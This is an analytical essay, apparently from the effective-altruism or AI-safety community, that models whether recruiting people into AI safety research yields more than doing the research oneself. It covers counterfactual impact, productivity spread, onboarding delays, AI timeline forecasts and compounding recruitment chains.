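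Absolute numbers are a better check. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by Kairos and Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, that programmes will train around 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026. The field had a little over a thousand full-time workers in 2025, so growth of 25% would add fewer than 300 jobs a year, or about one for every seven fellows. The true number of fellows per job must be lower, because some fellows do two or three programmes, some are still students, and people who leave the field free up jobs. The count of the field may also be too low. But even if the field added three times as many jobs, there would be more than two fellows for each one.

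What alumni say they gained from MATS partly fits this picture. Of the 106 survey respondents MATS analysed, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills add to what the field can do, whereas a reference mostly helps its holder get a job ahead of somebody else. References also save employers time, which Thomas-Walters accepts is valuable in itself.

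Places on the programmes are limited too. Kidd says that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows. If MATS has room for 120 fellows and someone persuades one more good student to apply, that student, if admitted, takes the place of the 120th fellow. Persuading an experienced researcher to become a mentor creates more places, which is probably worth more, even though the researcher was already in the field.

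Not everyone is easy to replace, however. 80,000 Hours reports that for some jobs only a small fraction of the hundreds of applicants have what the employer wants, that those few tend to get several offers, and that the best candidate is often much better than the next. Senior posts may stay empty. Weronika Żurek, whose review of talent constraints Thomas-Walters cites, finds shortages of senior mentors, experienced operators, field-builders and grantmakers. But experience alone doesn't seem to be enough to get a job. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were already making substantial efforts to join the field. People like these need an employer who can use them rather than a recruiter to persuade them.

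No one knows how many vacancies go unfilled for lack of a good candidate. MATS interviewed team leads and other staff at AI safety organisations about their needs, but presents the result as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. Thomas-Walters suggests collecting figures on how long vacancies stay open and how often organisations re-advertise them, and asking hiring managers what they would have done if their chosen candidate hadn't applied.

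The main reply to the worry about absorption is that more money is coming. One reader of Bergal's post expected much more funding for AI safety very soon, from donors who hold shares in Anthropic and from wider public concern about AI. The field would then be short of good people and projects to fund, and recruiting supplies both. Because recruiting takes time to work, this reader thought it should start as soon as possible. 80,000 Hours makes a similar point more cautiously, calling a surge of donations after an Anthropic stock-market listing plausible "though far from guaranteed".

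The reply is strongest for people who can start organisations or lead teams. More money can pay for more salaries immediately, but a new team also needs a leader, and donations don't produce managers with ten years' experience. A founder like Hobbhahn creates jobs for others, so recruiting one can ease the shortage of jobs instead of adding to the competition for them. MATS says that 10% of its pre-2025 alumni have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. For a student who would be the eighth applicant for a junior research post, the prospect of new money helps only if somebody uses it to create another post.

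### Several programmes, one recruit

The programmes' figures also can't be added together, because many people are surely counted more than once. A typical path leads from a student group to an online course and then to a fellowship, and each programme lists the person among its alumni. If the field had a little over a thousand people in 2025 and nearly 1,000 BlueDot alumni now work in it, those figures are hard to reconcile with the several hundred MATS alumni and everyone who came through a university group, unless they are largely the same people.

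Suppose a student group, a course and a fellowship each spend four months of staff time on the same recruit, who is otherwise like the one in the base case. There is a 30% chance that he would not have entered the field without them, and in that event he needed all three. Closing any one programme would have saved four months of staff time but lost the field 0.9 years of work, so each truthfully reports a multiplier of 2.7. But the three together spent a full year on him, so their joint multiplier is 0.9, and the staff would have done slightly more good by doing research.

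None of the programmes has made a mistake. Each is well worth running as long as the other two continue, and someone deciding whether to work at one can reasonably use the 2.7. A funder paying for all three can't, because it has to compare the whole year of work with what that work produced.

Evaluating groups one at a time can also understate their effect. If a university has two student groups and either would have been enough, closing just one would make no difference, so an evaluator who looked at each separately would recommend closing both. When Open Philanthropy analysed its 2020 survey, it split the credit to avoid counting anyone twice. If a respondent named coaching by 80,000 Hours, for example, half went to the organisation and half to the coach. This makes the totals add up, but the coach's half isn't an estimate of what would have happened without the coach.

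## Whether recruits are as productive as the recruiter

The naive version of the argument in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* assumes that you persuade one of your "equally talented" friends. This assumption matters because the multiplier would double from 0.9 to 1.8 if the recruit in the base case were as productive as the recruiter.

Someone who runs a reading group or an online course brings in many people she didn't choose, so she has to compare her own productivity with the average among her recruits. In research, that average can be far from the productivity of both the typical recruit and the best one.

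### How unequal research output is

Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), partly to help effective altruists decide whom to recruit. Their main source on science is a 2016 study by Roberta Sinatra and colleagues, who started with more than 450,000 physics papers and studied the 2,887 physicists who had long careers. In the model they fitted, a physicist at the 90th percentile gets 3.1 times as many citations as the median physicist, and one at the 99th percentile gets 7.5 times as many. The top 1% get about 7% of all citations.

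Physicists differ much less in how many papers they write than in how often they are cited. A physicist at the 99th percentile writes 3.8 times as many papers as the median physicist, and the top 1% write 4% of the total. That share is close to the 3.7% of output that the top 1% of applicants for jobs such as cook would produce.

Luck explains most of the variation between single papers, but it largely averages out over a career. Daniel and Todd conclude that a scientist's record after about 15 years partly predicts their later record. They also cite a finding that each extra point at the International Mathematical Olympiad is associated with 4.5% more citations in mathematics. Even so, after reviewing the evidence they were slightly less confident that very large, predictable differences in productivity are widespread.

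Popular summaries can overstate differences in productivity. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) suggests that someone at the 90th or 95th percentile could have several times the expected output of someone at the 80th. In the physics data, researchers at the 90th percentile have only about 50% more citations than those at the 80th.

Citations are also a poor measure of what AI safety is trying to achieve. A paper that mainly makes AI systems more capable can collect thousands, while a memo that improves a draft law or a year spent supervising three junior colleagues may collect none. Fame can also build on itself. In *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026) studied groups including fighter pilots, Olympic athletes and American scientists competing for grants. They note that it's unclear when very unequal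 success reflects runaway dominance and when it reflects a fair chance for skill to accumulate.

The true differences in productivity between AI safety researchers could be smaller than those in physics citations, or much larger. If a few ideas and organisations produce most of the field's value, start-ups may be a better comparison. Among companies that the investor Y Combinator has funded, the top 1% account for more than four-fifths of the total market value.

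### A worked example

Suppose that yearly output in AI safety is lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Output tends to take this shape when it is the product of many factors, such as skill, effort and choice of problem, because someone who is a little better at each ends up far ahead. Let the standard deviation of the logarithm be 1. This is an invented figure, slightly above the 0.87 that fits physicists' citations and well above the 0.57 that fits their paper counts. (A power law would give the very top even more weight, but Spain, Credé and colleagues (2017), in *Is individual job performance distributed according to a power law?*, dispute the evidence that job performance follows one.)

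In this example, a few very productive people pull the average up to 1.65 times the median, and 69% of researchers fall below that average. If recruits are a random sample of the field, the average recruit produces more than the median researcher but far less than a top one. The other numbers are the same as in the base case, so M is 1.8 times q. The last two columns of the table show the same calculation using the spread of physicists' citations and the spread of their paper counts.

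| Recruiter's rank as a researcher | Output (median = 1) | q | M | M with citation spread | M with paper spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 1 | 1.65 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| 90th percentile | 3.6 | 0.46 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 99th percentile | 10.2 | 0.16 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Recruiting the same person can therefore be a net gain or a net loss, depending on how productive the recruiter would have been as a researcher. On these numbers, researchers below about the 86th percentile would do more good by recruiting, and those above it would do more good by continuing their research. The choice of spread changes the size of the effect but not this pattern. The multiplier argument is much stronger for people with average research prospects than for the people the field would most like to hire as researchers.

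Few people know their percentile, though, least of all students. Someone with no idea where she would end up should expect to produce the mean amount rather than the median, because she has a small chance of being exceptional. For her, q is 1 and M is 1.8.

Signs of talent should affect a promising student's decision less than the table suggests. Suppose a test score has a correlation of 0.5 with the logarithm of later output. Someone who scores at the 99th percentile then has an M of about 0.6, twice the value for a researcher known to be that good, and someone at the 90th has an M of about 1.1. The student therefore has less reason to avoid recruiting than an established researcher of the same apparent rank. She may also learn a lot about her prospects by trying research for a year.

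### Better recruits than average

The example assumes that everyone attracts the same kind of recruit, which probably underrates good researchers. Kaufman applied to MATS after talking to Shlegeris, and might not have applied after talking to a less impressive stranger. Bergal suspects that groups, programmes and events work partly by letting newcomers talk to experts, ideally one-on-one.

But a researcher at the 99th percentile breaks even only if her recruits produce, on average, as much as a researcher at about the 96th. If her recruits were drawn at random from the top tenth of the field, M would be about 1.1. A researcher at the 90th percentile needs recruits who are only about a fifth more productive than the field's average, and a student group at a strong university could plausibly supply them.

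A recruiter can also find someone more productive than herself. If a median researcher spends a year recruiting one person at the 99th percentile and gets credit for only 30% of his work, M is still about 18. She would break even with about a one in 18 chance of recruiting such a person each year.

A recruiter doesn't need to impress recruits herself. Bergal would like to see retreats that connect promising students with professionals, and the organiser of a retreat needs to be good at choosing guests and booking a house. Two research organisations rejected Ryan Kidd before he took part in the MATS pilot and went on to co-lead the programme. Those rejections show little about how good a researcher he would have been, but very likely at least one of the hundreds of people MATS has supported is better.

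New recruits may be less productive than the people already in the field. One reader of Bergal's post guessed that perhaps half of those who start serious work on AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. If those people contribute nothing and the rest are unaffected, M in the base case falls to 0.45. Another reader replied that recruiting attracts the smartest people, who will use the same systems to improve their own work, and that very little of the field's impact comes from research.

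Employers' experience partly supports the pessimist. John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. They reported that senior engineers get far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, who often accept badly designed code that someone then has to rewrite. If that is typical, AI tools are widening the productivity gap between an experienced recruiter and her recruits, at least until the recruits gain experience.

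### Number against quality

A recruiter must also choose between approaching many people and concentrating on a few. In the lognormal example, a random member of the top tenth is worth 3.9 average recruits. If she could identify such people in advance, she should approach only them, unless doing so cut her number of recruits by about three quarters or more.

Nobody can recognise the best recruits so reliably. If she picks the top tenth by a score with the same correlation of 0.5, each is worth only about 2.2 average recruits. Being selective would then be worthwhile if it halved her number of recruits, but not if it cut the number to a third.

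*My notes on searching for outliers*, which summarises an article by Ben Kuhn, suggests a rule of thumb for such cases, which is to look at many candidates and keep those who are "maybe amazing" over those who are "probably good". 80,000 Hours similarly concludes that employers in fields where performance is very unequal should invest heavily in both advertising and selection.

MATS does roughly this. According to its application page, applicants first submit a general application with short answers and two references. On the empirical track, they then take one or two standardised tests of technical skill and "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. Those who pass apply to particular mentors' projects. MATS first reviewed applications centrally in summer 2026, according to its *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). An internal analysis of the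 process found that references from AI safety organisations were a stronger signal than any other type of reference. In the same analysis, MATS cautioned against expecting changes to selection alone to improve quality dramatically.

Weronika Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) gives one reason for that caution. Even the best assessments of candidates correlate only moderately with later job performance. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, and the largest get thousands of applications per cohort, so reviewers have little time for each. Żurek thinks reviewers may reject many of the most promising applicants more or less by chance.

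She also found that many fellowships admit fewer people than they have room for. This makes sense if a weak fellow would waste a scarce mentor's time, but a programme that followed Kuhn's rule would give some of those places to applicants it was unsure about.

Employers disagree about how long trials should be. Some told Teichman that a three-month fellowship is often too short to distinguish an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week trials, which would let them see four or five times as many people, though those people would produce less research.

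Careful selection also helps less if Thomas-Walters is right that the strongest applicants are the most likely to get into the field without help. If a programme doubles q from 0.5 to 1 by choosing more carefully, but c falls from 0.3 to 0.15, M stays at 0.9, so each recruit is worth no more to the recruiter than before, even though the programme's alumni look twice as impressive.

### The skills employers can't find

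A recruit's value also depends on the job he can do. In 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), 38 leaders of AI safety organisations said they struggle to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers and European citizens who know about AI. For *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, whose main difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk. The employers Teichman interviewed were short of senior researchers who could supervise others, and research taste was perhaps the hardest skill to develop.

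BlueDot's article ends by recommending its own free course as the way into the field, and MATS also trains people for these jobs. But their findings don't favour programmes for beginners, since a reading group for first-year students produces few people who can run a team next year.

Neav Topaz and colleagues claim in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026) that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. They use "generalists" to mean people who manage programmes, run operations, build the field or found organisations. In their experience, and that of organisations they know, a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while other vacancies may draw hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements.

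They blame the training programmes. The seven programmes they count for work other than research will train around 300 people in 2026, while research fellowships will train 2,000 or more. They also think the field now gets less from each additional researcher, especially outside the top 10%. In the lognormal example, the top tenth produce 39% of all output. If only their work counted, and the researcher at the 90th percentile were included among them, her M would fall from 0.8 to about 0.3.

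The post is partly an advertisement, since it announced a three-month training programme for generalists run by Kairos and Constellation. The hiring figures are anecdotal, and Topaz and colleagues do not name the organisations. They claim that generalists are harder to find than researchers, but decline to claim that generalists have more impact.

Other evidence partly supports them. Żurek's *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* (2026) analysed three years of AI safety vacancies on 80,000 Hours' job board. Research was the most common skill, listed in 43% of posts but only 8.6% of leadership posts, where management was far more common. These figures show what employers want, but a shortage also depends on who applies.

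*AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?* reports on eight interviews, mostly with organisations in governance and field-building, which suggest that junior generalists are plentiful and experienced ones are scarce. One leader of a small research organisation, however, said that hiring for operations was no longer among its main problems because it had found someone through a referral.

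A recruit of the scarce kind could change the calculation considerably. Żurek points out that a good head of operations might allow an organisation to hire several more researchers. Suppose a recruit in the base case allows it to hire two more, each half as productive as the recruiter, who would otherwise have done nothing for the field. The recruit is then worth as much as the recruiter, so q is 1 and M is 1.8.

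Finding such people may require looking outside the usual places, and employers disagree about how much outsiders need to learn. Several interviewees thought that a competent senior professional could learn enough about AI safety in weeks, while professional judgement takes years. A reader who used to run AI Safety ANZ, the group for Australia and New Zealand, doubted that this was possible without a lot of individual mentoring. Topaz and colleagues would hire outsiders for finance, law and personnel, but think that managing a programme requires enough knowledge of the field to spot opportunities that an outsider would miss. If they are right, an experienced manager whom a recruiter persuades to switch careers will still need someone to teach him about the field.

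## Time before recruits contribute

An experienced manager might learn enough about AI safety in weeks, as several employers believe, but most recruits need much longer. The base case allows two years from when the recruiter meets her recruit to when he starts to contribute. He could easily take that long, for example by spending six months making up his mind, six applying for and completing a twelve-week fellowship, six finding a job, and six in that job before his work outweighs what his colleagues lose by helping him.

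Actual delays vary widely. Hobbhahn got his copy of *Superintelligence* in 2015 and began doing safety research in 2022. Max Nadeau, now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, went to a retreat where someone offered him a job teaching at a machine-learning bootcamp. He had three weeks to learn the material, and the job led to an internship at Redwood. Nadeau had already learned practical machine-learning skills at university, whereas Hobbhahn had only just started university when he got the book. How far along someone is when a recruiter meets them probably affects the delay more than anything the recruiter does afterwards.

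Millwood counted onboarding twice because the recruiter has to learn her job too. Goldowsky-Dill doubted that the recruiter's own onboarding mattered to the comparison, since a new employee needs it in either job. For someone like Millwood, who was choosing between two new jobs, only the recruits' onboarding counts as extra time. An established researcher who switches to recruiting also loses time to her own onboarding, because she is already productive in her current job.

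Suppose the researcher in the base case recruits nobody in her first six months and one person a year after that. If she returns to research after one year, she will have recruited half a person on average, and M is 0.45 instead of 0.9. If she stays for three years, she will have recruited two and a half people, and M is 0.75. A short spell of recruiting therefore yields little for the time spent, even for someone who would be good at it, though it may help her find out whether she is good at it.

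### Why a later year may be worth less

The base case discounts later work by 8% a year. One reason to discount later work is that companies may deploy dangerous systems before the recruit is ready to make them safer. Another is that early results affect what everyone does later, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls course setting in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). If a field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner is worth more. Ord adds that some research has to go through a long series of stages, so adding people later can't make up for a late start. He was less certain of this than of his other points.

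AI systems may also do the research themselves. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two ways human and AI contributions could combine. If they add, a person who arrives late adds very little to what the machines produce. If instead humans direct the machines, the contributions multiply, and people who understand the problem well get far more out of the same AI. Expertise gained now would then be very valuable later, which favors recruits who finish their training in time over those still learning.

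But late work can also be worth more than early work. Someone who spends ten years making AI safer may find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway. Ord calls this problem nearsightedness, and in 2014 he thought it quite plausible that specific research was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later. On that view, later work should get a premium instead of a discount, and just removing the discount raises M in the base case to 1.5. The argument is probably weaker now that researchers can test the kinds of system they are worried about.

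### A deadline after year five

A steady discount may not fit if a single event ends the useful period. Suppose the recruit's work stops mattering five years after the day they met. He starts after two years, so only three of his ten working years count, and the discount reduces them to 2.3. With q at 0.5 and c at 0.3, M falls from 0.9 to about 0.34.

This takes c to be the chance that he would never have entered the field without her. She might instead bring his entry forward by three years. Without her, he would then have started just as the deadline passed and contributed nothing in time, so she gets credit for all three years and M is about 1.15.

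Without a deadline, the same speed-up gave an M of 1.15 if his career had a fixed end date and 0.62 if it didn't. With the deadline, M is 1.15 in both cases, because the end of his career no longer affects it.

The counterfactual share and the delay therefore have to be estimated together. A critic might deduct 70% because the recruit "would have got there eventually", and then deduct again because time is short. If "eventually" means after the deadline, the first deduction is a mistake. It should depend on how likely he was to be at work in time without the recruiter. In this example, she needs about an 87% chance that he wouldn't have been.

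| Time from meeting to useful work | No deadline, c = 0.3 | Deadline, c = 0.3 | Deadline, would otherwise have come after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.01 | 0.55 | 1.83 |
| 1 year | 0.97 | 0.48 | 1.59 |
| 2 years | 0.90 | 0.34 | 1.15 |
| 3 years | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.74 |
| 5 years | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |

A third year of delay reduces M by about 7% if there is no deadline and by more than a third if there is one. Onboarding alone could account for that extra year, since the range Millwood recalled for it spans a full year. A recruiter who expects a deadline should therefore care a lot about how much training her recruits still need, and a programme that gets people into jobs a few months sooner may do more good than one that finds slightly better people.

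The deadline also limits how long she should go on recruiting. Someone she meets in her second year has two years before the deadline. Even in the favourable case, where her recruits would otherwise have come too late, M for that year is 0.79, measured against the research she could have done instead. It falls to 0.41 in her third year and zero in her fourth. Because M is below 1 from the second year on, she should recruit for one year and then go back to research.

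In his paper, Ord recommended the same order over a longer period. He suggested putting more effort into growth, course setting and self-improvement over the following decade, and more into research on specific risks in the decades after that. He thought an early hour spent building a movement could very well produce a hundred hours of later work, partly because recruits would recruit others. He expected most of the risk to lie at least 25 years away, based on a survey of 174 experts. Their median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers.

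The decade he had in mind ended in 2024, so his argument for recruiting first also implies doing more direct work by now, especially for anyone who expects the remaining time to be shorter than he did. He thought some early research was necessary alongside recruiting, to show that the risk was credible and to give a movement something concrete to gather around.

### How fast recruits become useful

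Bergal thinks the delay is often short. When a reader of her post asked whether short timelines favour direct work, she replied that they count somewhat against outreach to much younger people, such as high-school students. But she has often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most recruiting still looks very good to her even if very little time is left.

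She has seen far more of these careers than most people. But like her team's surveys, her experience mostly covers people who succeeded, and a grantmaker usually meets them near the end of the process. Hobbhahn would have seemed to go from fellow to founder within months to someone who first met him at MATS. A one-year delay is also not enough by itself, because with the deadline and a c of 0.3, M is 0.48, about half of what recruiting needs to break even. Her conclusion also requires recruits who would otherwise have come late or not at all. She is clearly right about high-school students, most of whom would contribute nothing before such a deadline.

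The reader who guessed that half of new entrants would never catch up with AI research ability expects AI to surpass top human experts in 2028, and would already put less effort into the early stages of recruiting. The person who replied that little of the field's impact comes from research said that most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the risk, and some from building tools that help governments and companies coordinate.

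The first reader agreed that the objection applies much less to policy and communications. But newcomers who can't contribute to research may struggle to get started in other work too, because potential mentors gain nothing from working with them. The reader also expected that people who know little about AI safety won't be able to fall back on managing AI agents, since another agent could do that job.

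This seems plausible for research, where recruits compete directly with AI, but less convincing for policy work such as persuading a minister. Policy recruits still face a deadline, since a law does little good if it arrives after the systems it was meant to restrain. If the five-year deadline marks the point when AI overtakes human researchers, then also halving recruits' output, as the reader's guess implies, would count much of the same loss twice.

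### How much time there may be

Millwood was usually a little sceptical of arguments from urgency, because people seem to make them at all times. Recent AI progress gives little support to his scepticism. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts also underestimated it, as did Todd in his own forecasts from March 2025. Those who overestimated it were mostly leaders of AI companies, and they did so only slightly.

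The shortest prominent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and they have moved a lot within a year. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) forecast when AI would reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Daniel Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's was mid-2030. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and clarified that the forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, with no allowance for governments slowing it down.

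In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of them, had given the superhuman researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029.

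If they are right, a recruit who meets his recruiter in November 2026 and needs two years to prepare may well start work after AI can do any job he has trained for. But much of the change came from a single report. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that OpenAI soon published richer data and found only a small acceleration on a similar measure.

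Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI developments, argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the update is in the right direction but goes too far. He puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it has no fallback in case things take longer.

At the other end of the range, Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Ord cites this date in *Broad Timelines* (March 2026) but argues against choosing any single one. His own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Transformative AI here means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress. He wrote this before the METR report, and in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an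 interview recorded in July, he still thought transformative AI was likely a decade away.

Forecasters disagree partly about which event to forecast, since an AI could replace programmers years before it replaced everyone who works remotely. Ord's date is the closest match to the deadline in the calculation, because he mainly wants to know by when people must have had their impact on AI, as he explained in the EA Forum discussion of *Broad Timelines*.

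An uncertain deadline also lowers M less than a fixed one, as his forecast shows. He gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, 20% within five, and 50% by 2038. If we interpolate linearly between those points, the recruit in the base case can expect about seven of his ten working years to come before it arrives. M is then about 1.1 with no other discount and about 0.67 with the 8% discount, but a recruiter who chose 8% partly because AI might arrive soon should not apply both.

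Ord draws a similar conclusion about books. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so on his numbers it keeps 80% of the value it would have if timing didn't matter. He counts training promising students in AI safety as another kind of work that is slow to produce results, and thinks people in the field probably underrate such work. If someone's best option before considering timelines would take five to ten years to produce results, he guesses that it remains their best option about half the time once they consider them. However, he points out that AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later. This raises the value of direct work done today, which is the work a recruiter gives up. The increase is sometimes larger than the value slower work loses because it might arrive too late.

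One reader replied to Ord that most people should concentrate on short timelines anyway, although this reader gave only a 25% chance of fully automated AI research within two and a half years and 50% within five. It is easier to plan for a world like the present one, and the reader thought work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if there turns out to be more time, more so than work aimed at long timelines does if there turns out to be less. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* supports part of this, since direct work on urgent problems also builds a research community that can turn to other problems later. But it adds that delaying some work for longer timelines has drawbacks. Recruiting at universities is probably an example, since a group that starts next year will miss the students who graduate this year.

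## Recruits who recruit others

The break-even formula counts only the people a recruiter brings in directly. If one of them later persuades a colleague to join the field, the colleague's work also depends partly on the original recruiter, and so does the work of anyone the colleague brings in. The most ambitious claims for recruiting rely on chains like this.

### The haste consideration

Wage (2012), in *The haste consideration*, put the best-known version of the idea on the 80,000 Hours blog. He was writing about effective altruism as a whole, not AI safety. He thought that most people, if they were strategic about it, could convince one person at least as effective as themselves in less than two years. He then asked readers to compare two lives:

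- You do nothing altruistic for two years, then spend the rest of your life improving the world as much as you can.
- You spend the two years convincing one person who is at least as effective as you and who would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. After that, you do nothing altruistic yourself.

The person you convince starts when you would have started and does at least as much good as you would have done. Two years of recruiting are therefore worth at least as much as everything you could do in the decades that follow. Wage concluded that your next two years are plausibly more valuable than all the rest, and that resources for improving the world are "vastly more valuable" if you have them sooner. He advised people choosing a career to count years of study without any altruistic work as a major drawback. In a forum post, *Altruistic recklessness*, Pat (2013) inferred that people who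 want to give only part of their time and money should give most of that part early.

Many people objected that someone who waits two years might then convince ten others, which would surely be better than convincing one. Wage replied that the recruit is by assumption at least as good at improving the world as you are, so if you would have convinced ten people, the recruit will do something at least as good.

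The reply is correct, but only because the assumptions already contain the conclusion. "At least as effective" sets the relative quality, q, at 1 or more. It also covers the recruit's success at recruiting, so it implies a chain of later recruits. "Otherwise have done nothing" sets the counterfactual share, c, at 1. There is also no delay, because the recruit is ready to start as soon as the two years are up.

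In the base case, q is 0.5 and c is 0.3, so with a 40-year career the recruit's remaining 38 years are worth 5.7 of the recruiter's own. Wage's claim that the two years spent recruiting outweigh the rest of the recruiter's life is then badly wrong. But 5.7 is still nearly three times the two years she gave up, so recruiting beats direct work before any discount for lateness. The multiplier argument therefore works with much weaker recruits than the haste consideration does. The 8% discount reduces the 5.7 to about 1.6, which makes direct work the better choice.

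### Adding up the generations

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further recruits each recruit brings in, counted in recruits of equal value. One recruit brings in R others, who bring in R² between them, and so on. If R is below 1, the total is finite:

**1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)**

The recruiter's multiplier rises by the same factor.

| R | Total recruits per first recruit | M, base case | M, kinder inputs |
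|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 2.9 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 1.00 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.12 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 5.7 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4.5 | 14 |

The recruiter in the base case breaks even at an R of about 0.10, which is one further recruit of equal value for every ten. The requirement of equal value makes this harder to reach. If the people her recruits bring in also have a counterfactual share of 0.3, about one recruit in three has to bring somebody in. If those people start work five years after the recruits who persuaded them, the discount removes about a third of their value, and the requirement rises to one recruit in two.

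A deadline further reduces what recruits can add by recruiting others. Suppose again that work stops mattering five years after the recruiter meets her recruit. Someone the recruit persuades on his first day in the field needs two years to prepare and has one year left to work, so that person contributes about a third as much as the recruit does. Anyone he persuades a year later arrives too late. Even if one recruit in five persuaded someone on the first day, and that person would never have entered the field otherwise, M would rise only from 0.34 to about 0.37.

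The formula also overstates the value of recruiting if recruits attract newcomers simply by doing good research, because the recruiter would have attracted some that way too. If every year of research attracts newcomers in proportion to its value, both sides of the comparison grow by the same factor and M doesn't change. Compounding strengthens the case for recruiting only to the extent that her recruits bring in more people, relative to the research they do, than she would have.

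If R is exactly 1, every generation is as large as the one before, so the sum grows without limit and the formula gives no answer. If R is above 1, each generation is larger than the last, which can happen only for a short time. If 1,100 people each recruited one person every two years, as Wage thought most could, and all their recruits did the same, within about 46 years the group would include everyone alive.

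### Why the chain slows down

Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005), in *The power of a good idea*, applied epidemic models to the spread of Feynman diagrams, a method of organising calculations in particle physics, among physicists after the Second World War. This spread is unusually well documented. In their models, the reproduction number is the number of people a typical adopter passes the idea on to when nearly everyone is still open to it. As more people adopt the idea, fewer remain to persuade. In the simplest version, if the reproduction number is 2, a typical adopter passes the idea on to only one person once half of the available people have adopted it.

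New arrivals can keep the supply of potential recruits from running out. Bettencourt and colleagues found that adoption didn't level off in the six to eight years they studied, partly because new physics students kept arriving. In the United States, the number of these students doubled about every six years. More than 80% of the early adopters in each country were graduate students or postdocs, since older physicists mostly didn't learn the method.

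Their average estimates of the reproduction number were about 7 for the United States, 6 for the Soviet Union and 17 for Japan. There is no good reason to expect similar numbers in AI safety. Learning the diagrams made physicists better at the job they already had, whereas a recruit to AI safety may have to change careers. The estimates also count everyone who adopted the method, including those who would have learned it from somebody else. And they extend well past the data. In the best-fitting version for the United States, a physicist spreads the diagrams for about 22 years, but the records cover only six.

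AI safety may also end up with more willing people than jobs. If so, a recruit who persuades a friend to apply adds little to R.

### What an earlier start is worth

In *The Haste Consideration, Revisited*, Brian Tomasik calculated how much a head start adds when growth eventually stops. His example runs for 23 periods, with sizes of 1, 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 36 and 46 in the first eight and 50 in each of the remaining fifteen, for a total of 884. If the series starts one step further along, at 2, the total is 933. The head start seems to nearly double everything during the first few periods, but it adds only 5.5% over the whole series, because it replaces one period at size 1 with an extra period at size 50.

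Tomasik thinks even this is too generous for most movements. Many shrink or disappear after a few years, as Occupy Wall Street did, so starting earlier may only make them peak and decline sooner. He still thinks recruiting can matter a great deal if society might otherwise never adopt an idea, but he disputes the claim that recruiting this year is vastly better than recruiting next year.

He also applied the haste reasoning to the past. If an activist movement was growing by 50% a year in 1975, a year of work then should have been worth 58 times as much as a year of work in 1985, and 191,751 times as much as one in 2005. He found it hard to believe that one activist in his readers' parents' generation mattered as much as almost 200,000 in the readers' own generation. Someone like the philosopher Peter Singer, who helped found the modern animal-rights movement, might come close, but Tomasik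 presumed that the movement would have emerged without him, perhaps a few years later or slightly smaller. The comparison is a little unfair to Wage, who didn't claim that 50% growth could last for thirty years. But if it can't, the advantage of acting early is limited in the way the series illustrates.

Tomasik's main exception is for artificial general intelligence (AGI). If its arrival fixes the values that shape the future, only the support a movement has at that moment matters, not the long plateau afterwards. In his series, a head start gives a movement a size of 24 instead of 14 if AGI arrives in the fifth period, but the size is 50 either way if it arrives in the tenth.

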